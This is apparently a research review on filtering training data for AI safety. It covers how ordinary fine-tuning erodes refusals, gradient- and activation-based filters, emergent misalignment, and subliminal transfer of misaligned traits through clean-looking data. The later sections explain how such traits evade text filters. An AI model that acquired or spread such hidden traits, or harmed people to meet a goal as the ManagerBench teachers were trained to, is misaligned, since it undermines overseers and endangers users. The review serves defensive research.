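Most evidence on removing toxic text comes from pretraining. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that filtering C4 with a classifier made the output of models trained on it less toxic, and that stricter filters tended to reduce toxicity further. But *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering also made models worse at identifying toxicity. This matters for safety training because a model that can't recognise a harmful request is less likely to refuse it.

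Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the online forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements. Without any correction, their output also became more toxic, at least up to a 4chan share of 20%.

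The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic an automatic classifier rated the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
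| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while it writes. Li and colleagues think steering works better after training on 4chan data because the model represents toxicity more distinctly, so they can suppress it with less effect on everything else. Beyond 10% 4chan data, steering became less effective again.

The benefit was much smaller for supervised fine-tuning, at only 1.7 points. These results therefore support keeping some toxic text in pretraining data more than they support leaving it in an instruction-tuning set. None of these experiments tested the effect of leaving toxic responses in an instruction-tuning set.

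Maini and colleagues found a similar drawback to filtering in 1.7-billion-parameter models. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, after instruction tuning and then further tuning on ordinary mathematics problems. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered data and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest pages. The researchers attribute the increase to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe text. Their filter was very strict, keeping only pages scored 0 out of 5, so a filter that removed just the worst pages might not have the same effect.

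In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared models pretrained only on safe text with models that also saw rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe before instruction tuning. The safest models started with safe text and received the extra material from 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. This is better evidence that the extra material helps than that removing toxic text does harm, because the models trained only on safe text lacked both. The two studies share several authors and use the same model size, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

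### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing text to take away a model's knowledge of a subject can make later refusal training easier. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole medical documents with filtering individual medical tokens.

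To find these tokens, they trained a classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Its F1 was 0.894. They then changed the training loss to

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In one version, called loss masking, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaced each medical token in the text.

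Removal had by far the larger effect. The largest model did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly weakened the models' knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models, which could already chat, to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests from Alpaca. The model pretrained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model pretrained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

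Rathi and Radford argue that this only seems to contradict the studies of toxicity, because the tasks are different. A model that has never trained on medical terms can learn to refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to learn from examples which combinations are toxic. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

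The explanation also implies that the method has limited use. A developer could train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous questions within it. The explanation gives no reason to expect that deleting toxic words would help a model recognise abuse, and the experiment did not test this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities" but noting that whether a text is harmful can depend on context.

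### Rewriting the response or keeping the refusal

Developers can often replace the harmful part of an example instead of deleting the whole example. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately harmful web pages to explain the danger or the history. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into requests followed by refusals, and some of those into short lessons about ethics. Adding the rewritten pages to the safest ones lowered the attack success rate from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

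Those changes were to pretraining data, but the same idea works for instruction tuning. If the response to the flatmate request gives instructions for secret filming, the developer can replace it with a refusal and keep the request. *WildGuard* describes a similar replacement during live chats, where the moderation model replaced a chatbot's answer with a refusal whenever it detected harm. The attack success rate on 2,000 harmful requests fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.4%. This suggests that a moderation model can find most of the examples that need replacing, but it does not show how well a model would learn from the replacements.

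*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier results in which refusals making up about 5% of a fine-tuning set were often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic requests. A word list that deleted those refusals would therefore remove much of the safety training while barely shrinking the set.

The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Some responses gave a stock refusal followed by a reason, while others gave only the reason. In the flatmate example, the second kind would drop "I can't help with that" and keep the sentence about the crime.

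With stock refusals, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered 71% with reasons alone and 80% when the reason named the specific act in the request. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. This is a large gain in usefulness for a small loss of safety, though a developer of a public chatbot might still object. The results also mean that a filter should not identify good safety examples by looking for stock refusal phrases.

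Adding good examples can partly offset the toxic ones that a filter misses. *Optimus* (2025) reports that chatbots still learned toxic behaviour when developers fine-tuned them on filtered data. Adding "healing data", meant to counteract the remaining toxic examples, worked much better than filtering alone, but it was not enough when the toxicity classifier was biased or inaccurate.

Some developers now combine filtering with separate safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. They then trained a second copy of the pretrained model specifically on safety data and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. This keeps unwanted text out of pretraining while giving the model examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Developers still need to check the rest of the instruction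 data, since examples with no toxic content can also weaken a model's refusals.

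## Why can harmless-looking examples weaken a model's safety training, and can they be found?

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions can undo much of a model's safety training. He et al. tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 520 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-3.5 gave the response the top harmfulness rating. The attack success rate rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 34.6% after one pass through Alpaca, or to 44.8% after one pass through Dolly instead. They had used keywords to delete openly harmful examples from both datasets. They had also deleted refusals, which might have limited the damage if kept.

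Harmless-looking examples contain little that a toxicity filter can detect. Luxi He and colleagues therefore scored examples by their likely effect on the model, and several later filters do the same. These filters can find groups of examples that damage safety training far more than average, but removing them usually prevents only part of the damage.

### Why ordinary examples have this effect

Almost every instruction-tuning example shows a request followed by an answer, so tuning makes a model more likely to answer any request. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Llama 3 8B's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. One pattern in the activations separated harmful from harmless requests, and another, nearly independent, separated answers from refusals. After tuning on ordinary data, the model still represented harmful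 and harmless requests differently, but its activations on harmful requests had shifted towards answering.

The model therefore seems to recognise harmful requests as well as before but refuse fewer of them. This evidence is indirect, since the shift accompanies the loss of safety but may not cause it.

The first few words of a response may matter most in determining whether a model refuses. A safety-trained model often starts a refusal with "I'm sorry", and He and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary examples makes it start with something else, such as "1." for a list. Once a response starts like an answer, the model is likely to continue answering.

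### Matching examples by representation

To find the responsible examples, He and colleagues started with ten harmful requests and harmful answers to them. For each example, harmful or ordinary, they took the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the response. They then selected the 100 ordinary examples whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful ones.

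This method, called representation matching, works like the embedding searches for test questions, except that the embeddings come from the model the developer is about to train.

### Matching examples by gradient

Gradient matching estimates what a training step on one example would do to the model's loss on another. The gradient of the loss has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ′. If the model trains on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

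$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z';\theta)$$

where η is the learning rate. This is a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small steps.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the gradients of its loss were (3, 1) for a harmful answer and (2, 0) for a list of planets. Their dot product is 3×2 + 1×0 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the list would lower the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.06, making that answer more likely. A step on an example with the gradient (−1, 2) would raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.01.

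He et al. used only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether a model is refusing. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, because otherwise the method favoured short responses.

Comparing examples only with harmful answers failed. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores should have been the safest, but tuning on them gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 with the highest scores. The researchers therefore added a safe reference set, with the same ten requests followed by refusals, and used the score

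$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where g(z) is the example's scaled gradient and the other two are averages over the reference sets. An example might make a harmful answer more likely just by making fluent English more likely, which would help a refusal equally. The subtraction cancels such shared effects.

The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, after tuning on 100 examples of each kind.

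| Examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to harmful ones by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8 | 17.5 |

The ordinary Alpaca examples that the methods selected did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. The rankings were less reliable on other datasets. On Dolly, the examples with the lowest gradient scores did more damage than random ones. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the order from representation matching was reversed, with 18.3% for the closest examples and 47.3% for the most distant.

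The model was trained only on each group of 100 examples, with five passes over each group. In a full training set, other examples would dilute the effect, which is probably why training on all of Alpaca did less damage than training on the worst 100 examples alone.

### Lists and mathematics

The riskiest examples look harmless, such as requests for five ways to stay motivated, three planets in the solar system or the sum of 2 and 6. All the top Alpaca examples selected by representation matching had answers in list form. Gradient matching selected a more varied group, in which 45 of the 100 requests asked for a list. When hate speech replaced illegal activities as the harmful reference set, 32 of the 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

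He and colleagues then tested these formats. Tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the responses of 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the list format can weaken safety training whatever the subject.

Developers can't delete all lists and mathematics, because users want both. He and colleagues instead tried keeping the safest problems in GSM8K. Tuning on the 100 with the lowest gradient scores gave an attack success rate of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% before tuning to 19.2% with the safer problems and 21.0% with the random ones. The model may therefore have learned less from the safer problems, although the differences are small and could be due to chance.

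### Why the score depends on the model

An ordinary text embedding comes from a separate model, so two texts are equally similar whichever chatbot the developer is training. But representations and gradients depend on the chatbot's own parameters, so the same example can be risky for one model and harmless for another. In a second model, the list of planets might have the gradient (−2, 0), and training on it would make the harmful answer less likely. An example's score can also change during training, since every step changes the parameters.

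Models differ in how they react to the same data. Zhang and colleagues tuned two similar models on 10,000 Alpaca examples and tested them on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because tuned models often answer them. The attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 23.8% for Llama 3 8B, but from 11.0% to 61.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Still, a ranking from one model is often useful for another. He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B's representations to select examples from Alpaca. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on these examples gave an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. The gap was smaller for Google's Gemma 7B, at 49.3% against 34.2%.

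### Layer-aware filtering

Representation matching used the model's final layer, which may not be the best layer to use. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for the layer that most influences refusals. They wrote 110 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill" in "kill time", because small changes to a model can affect whether it refuses these. They then strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted the refusals. The most influential layer was the 13th in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 18th in Qwen2.5 7B.

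Their filter, LARF, compares each training example with two reference sets at that layer. Both sets contain the same 100 harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. If r is the example's representation, the score is

$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where r_unsafe and r_safe are the averages of the two sets.

On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 3.5% before tuning. It rose to 39.0% after tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples and to 18.5% after tuning on random ones, but fell to 0% after tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues do not report whether the model tuned on the lowest-scoring examples also refused more harmless requests.

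Many of the risky responses were also lists, but the share varied by model. Lists made up 87% of the responses in the 1,000 Alpaca examples that were riskiest for Llama 3.1 and 52% in those riskiest for Llama 3, compared with 28% in the whole set. The risky responses were also more than twice as long as the average.

The benefits were smaller when the researchers used LARF to clean data for particular tasks. They took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, and removed the 2,000 riskiest. For Qwen2.5 tuned on code, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 31.5%, compared with 37.5% for the random baseline. For Llama 3.1 tuned on mathematics, both rates were 14.5%. Task scores changed by less than a point.

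### DataShield

DataShield, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built, measures whether a training response is more compliant than the response the model would have given anyway. They took 100 harmful requests, each with an answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the answers. The result, v, is a direction that points towards compliance. An example's score is

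$$\text{score}(x) = (h(y') - h(y))\cdot v$$

where h stands for the average activations over a response, y′ is the response in the training set and y is the model's own. Generating a response to every request would take too long, so in practice the filter replaces h(y) with the activations at the end of the request.

DataShield uses the layer where answers and refusals differ most clearly. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5, almost the same layers Li and colleagues found by counting refusals. Methods this different are unlikely to agree so closely by chance.

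Zhang and colleagues tuned models on 10,000 examples, then repeated the tuning without the riskiest 20%. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, in per cent:

| Model and data | Before tuning | Unfiltered | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
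| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 26.8 |

Filtering helped every time, but only Llama 3 tuned on Alpaca came close to its original safety. After tuning on filtered Dolly, Llama 3 still answered 60% of the harmful requests. The experiment did not include a comparison with a random 20% of the examples removed, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. The results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are doubtful because two rows repeat the paper's figures for Llama 3, which looks like a copying error.

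In Dolly, the riskiest examples were mostly open-ended questions and requests to brainstorm, while the safest were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. A few of the risky examples were not entirely harmless. One response tells a child how to fake a fever to stay home from school, and a strict toxicity filter might have caught it.

### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company first trains on all the data and tests the result, and it filters only if the model fails. The filter estimates how each example would affect a simple measure of safety,

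$$S = \text{logit}(\text{“I”}) - \text{logit}(\text{“Sure”})$$

for a harmful request. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token. The models in the study usually started refusals with "I", while models that had lost their safety training usually started with "Sure". An example's harmfulness score is

$$H(x) = g(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x))\cdot\nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

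where L is the training loss, θ₀ stands for the original parameters and g is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of L, so a positive H means that the example would lower S.

GradShield bases its removal threshold on how the scores are distributed, rather than removing a fixed share of examples. If the scores form two distinct groups, it sets the threshold between them. Otherwise it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. The company then retrains the original model and tests it again. If the new model is unsafe or has become bad at its task, the company adjusts the threshold. If no adjustment works, it rejects the data.

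The GradShield paper's summary reports an attack success rate consistently below 6%, but this comes mostly from tests with openly harmful data. When 100 harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, GradShield cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 98% to 1%, while Llama Guard, a moderation model, cut it to 7%. With another harmful set, the rate after GradShield was 6%. When 90% of the data was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering.

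GradShield's advantage was larger with 100 examples that give the assistant a new identity but contain no openly harmful content. Without filtering, these examples raised the rate to 75%. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it to 29%, Llama Guard to 53%, and GradShield to 1%. The examples came from earlier research on how tuning breaks safety, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether GradShield prevents the damage from an ordinary dataset such as Alpaca, so their figures are not comparable with those for DataShield.

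### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the requests had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

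A toxicity filter would not flag the insecure code, but a security expert could. Some traits can also pass through unrelated text, where the expert would have nothing to flag. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect the code to the later behaviour. They collected harmful responses from two models already trained on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful responses. The table shows how well the scores separated the two kinds of code, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

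| Model that computed the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The 0.865 score for Mistral shows a clear connection, but only after the model has become misaligned. Before that, the scores were close to chance, so a developer could not have used them to remove the insecure code in advance. The method is more useful for tracing the cause of misalignment after it appears.

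The result also depends on which model's responses the developer uses. When the tuned Qwen model computed the gradients of Mistral's harmful responses, the AUC fell to 0.247. A filter based on those scores would mostly have removed the secure code and kept the insecure code.

### Filtering a million examples

Reddy and colleagues also used gradients to filter all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing one for each example would be impractical. Their method compresses the gradient to 64 numbers for each layer it uses. It also computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, so it doesn't have to work backwards through the rest of the model. This cut computing time by about 92%.

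They used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, to compare each example with 43,469 unsafe responses, and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. They then tuned four other models on the rest. They measured safety with a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. The table gives the jailbreak's success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Tuned model | Unfiltered | Random 20% removed | LLM judge | He and colleagues' method | Gradient tracing |
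|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. For Qwen3, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. These results are solid evidence that the method finds something a judge reading the text misses, since all the filters removed the same number of examples and random removal did not help the three smaller models. For Llama 3.1 8B, random removal accounts for 2 points of the 4.7-point drop. The improvements were smaller, 3 to 7 points, against an attack spread over several turns of conversation.

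The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on most tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. They also refused harmless requests about as often, so they did not become safer just by refusing more. The researchers are affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that specialises in selecting training data, but they published the filtered set so others can check the results.

### What the filter removes

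Removing more data made the models safer only up to a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as Reddy and colleagues increased the share of data removed from 0% to 20%. When they removed 40%, the rate rose to 39.0%.

One possible reason is that the filter also removes examples that teach safe behaviour. At the 20% setting, it deleted 39% and 41% of two safety collections, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The LLM judge removed similar shares, so the problem is not specific to gradient-based filtering. Developers could exempt the safety collections from filtering. Reddy and colleagues released an online tool that lets developers filter only the parts they choose.

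The other removals don't fit a simple pattern. The filter removed a larger share of short programming tasks, arithmetic word problems and records of program crashes than of algebra and calculus. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had found that risky responses were longer than average, but in Tülu 3 the removed examples were clearly shorter in six of the eleven main sources. Reddy and colleagues stress that these features may not cause the damage. Testing whether they do would require removing only the crash records, for example, and retraining.

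### Costs and reference examples

Representation-based filters need much less computing time than most gradient-based ones. Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples using Llama 3 on one GPU, which took 10 minutes with LARF, half an hour with DataShield and 3.5 hours with He and colleagues' gradient matching. SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the examples, took 40 hours on two GPUs. At these speeds, the 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT would take about 37 hours with LARF, 108 hours with DataShield and a month with gradient matching. GradShield's scoring takes about as long as one pass of training. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tülu 3 in about an hour, but they used eight faster GPUs and a much smaller model.

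All these filters need access to a model's internals. A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model through an online service can't run them on that model, so the provider would have to.

The choice of reference examples can matter as much as the method. In one test, He and colleagues reduced the number of harmful examples from ten to five, and the attack success rate for the top-ranked Alpaca examples fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. The smaller set missed many of the risky examples. Hu and colleagues report that GradShield needs only one harmful request, because scores based on one request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others. But they measured this on a mixture of ordinary and harmful datasets, which are easier to tell apart than the examples within one ordinary set.

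Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and recommend combining it with training methods that protect refusals. Adding safety examples can also help. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding 100 of them cut the attack success rate for the new-identity data from 75% to 8% without any filtering, but only from 98% to 93% for the openly harmful data.

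## Can harmful traits pass through data whose text is clean?

In experiments, a model trained on another model's outputs sometimes takes on that model's preferences or harmful tendencies, even when the outputs are lists of numbers or correct answers to science questions. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when both models started from the same parameters, and in open models it often disappears when the training set-up changes.

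### From numbers to owls

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of the experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) telling it to love a particular animal. The teacher then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and a filter deletes every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining outputs without the system prompt. They then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

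*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline when their teacher model preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teacher models to behave badly in general. Their student models picked up the misaligned behaviour from number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

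Gisler and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with ordinary English. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was prompted to love dolphins and paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A language-model judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with dolphins. After training on 10,000 paraphrases, a student named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a control student, whose teacher had no system prompt. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins instead, the student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points.

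In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B teachers on bad medical or sports responses until 83.3% of the teachers' test responses were misaligned. The teachers then answered ordinary requests on many subjects, and another model filtered out any harmful answers. Students fine-tuned on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students fine-tuned on answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6% of the time, although they were trained on six times as many examples.

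The filter may have missed some subtly bad advice in the ordinary answers, which is less likely to have happened with the mathematics data. But tuning on harmless mathematics can weaken a model's safety by itself, and the 6.7% figure comes from a model with no extra tuning, so the teacher's hidden trait may account for only part of the rise.

### Why the subject of the outputs may not matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher whatever the outputs are about. Suppose both start from parameters θ₀ and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. Let J stand for how fast the model's outputs change as each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by approximately

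$$\delta = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the learning rate. The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the teacher has moved by (3, 1). On some number prompt, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 3 − 2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, −0.2). Its second parameter has moved away from the teacher's, but its overall distance from the teacher has fallen from 3.16 to 3.14.

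The argument assumes that the two models share a starting point, that the teacher is still close to it, and that the student takes a single small step to imitate the teacher's outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the student will keep moving in the same direction throughout a long training run. The student can also move too little to affect its behaviour, or not move at all. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher had a different prompt but the same parameters as the student.

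Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognise the digits. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

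The training steps pointed only slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.008. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. A small bias can evidently add up over many steps.

A shared starting point also matters in this kind of experiment. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) averaged the outputs of teachers that started from different parameters. Adding one such teacher cut the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 34.8%.

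### What a language model learns from the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a trait passes to a student model when the teacher model got it from a prompt. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which makes it more likely to mention cats. The shift also changes which numbers the teacher picks, in ways that have no meaningful connection to cats. A student trained on those numbers can learn to reproduce the choices by learning the same shift, and it then starts to prefer cats too.

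Their experiments support this explanation. When they removed the shift from the teacher but kept its prompt, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the shift without any prompt, students still acquired the trait. Undoing the student's own learned shift removed more than half of the effect but not all of it, so the explanation is probably incomplete. It still helps predict which traits will transfer. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, neither adding the shift directly nor training on the numbers made the model prefer the animal.

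The effect is fragile in open models. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of three models.

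How often a student shows the trait also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

### Transfer between different base models

Subliminal learning from number sequences mostly fails when teacher and student have different base models. Blank and colleagues' account suggests this is because the same shift in activations affects number choices differently in each model. A shift taken from OLMo 3 made numbers from a Qwen teacher harder for OLMo 3 to predict. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between models than within one.

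There are exceptions when the data covers more varied subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between models, though Gisler and colleagues note that the text still contained associations with the trait.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the most worrying exception. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing than the original to risk harming people to meet a business goal, and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then fine-tuned smaller models on answers from one version or the other and tested them on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and someone's safety.

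IBM's Granite 4.1 8B avoided harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 27.7 points. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and almost absent in Granite. A teacher can make many more meaningful choices of wording in written reasoning than in a list of numbers, so part of this transfer may work differently than in the owl experiment.

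### Why text filters miss the signal

These examples contain no benchmark question or banned phrase for an n-gram filter to find. Embeddings don't help either, because a list of random numbers means the same whichever teacher wrote it. A language-model judge has the same difficulty. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove references to the teacher's favourite animal from several kinds of data, including lists of names and news summaries, but students still acquired the preference.

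The signal is in how often a teacher chooses one acceptable token over another. Tang and Yen found that their two teachers' predictions differed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words. The word "how" was one of these divergence tokens in 35% of its occurrences in the risk-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the cautious teacher's. Deleting every "how" would therefore remove many harmless occurrences and leave most of the signal. To find the divergence tokens, a developer has to run both teachers on the text.

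Tests that use the model itself may work better than filters that examine only the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of clean-looking data that carries a trait correlate with the shift in the teacher's activations. This could help check data for a suspected trait, but it is not yet a way to filter for unknown ones.

Sometimes there is no teacher text to filter. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own responses and the misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student's misalignment rate reached 67.2%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing harmful responses before each training step did not lower the rate. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can even pass through the single score a judge model gives each response.

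### How well the countermeasures work

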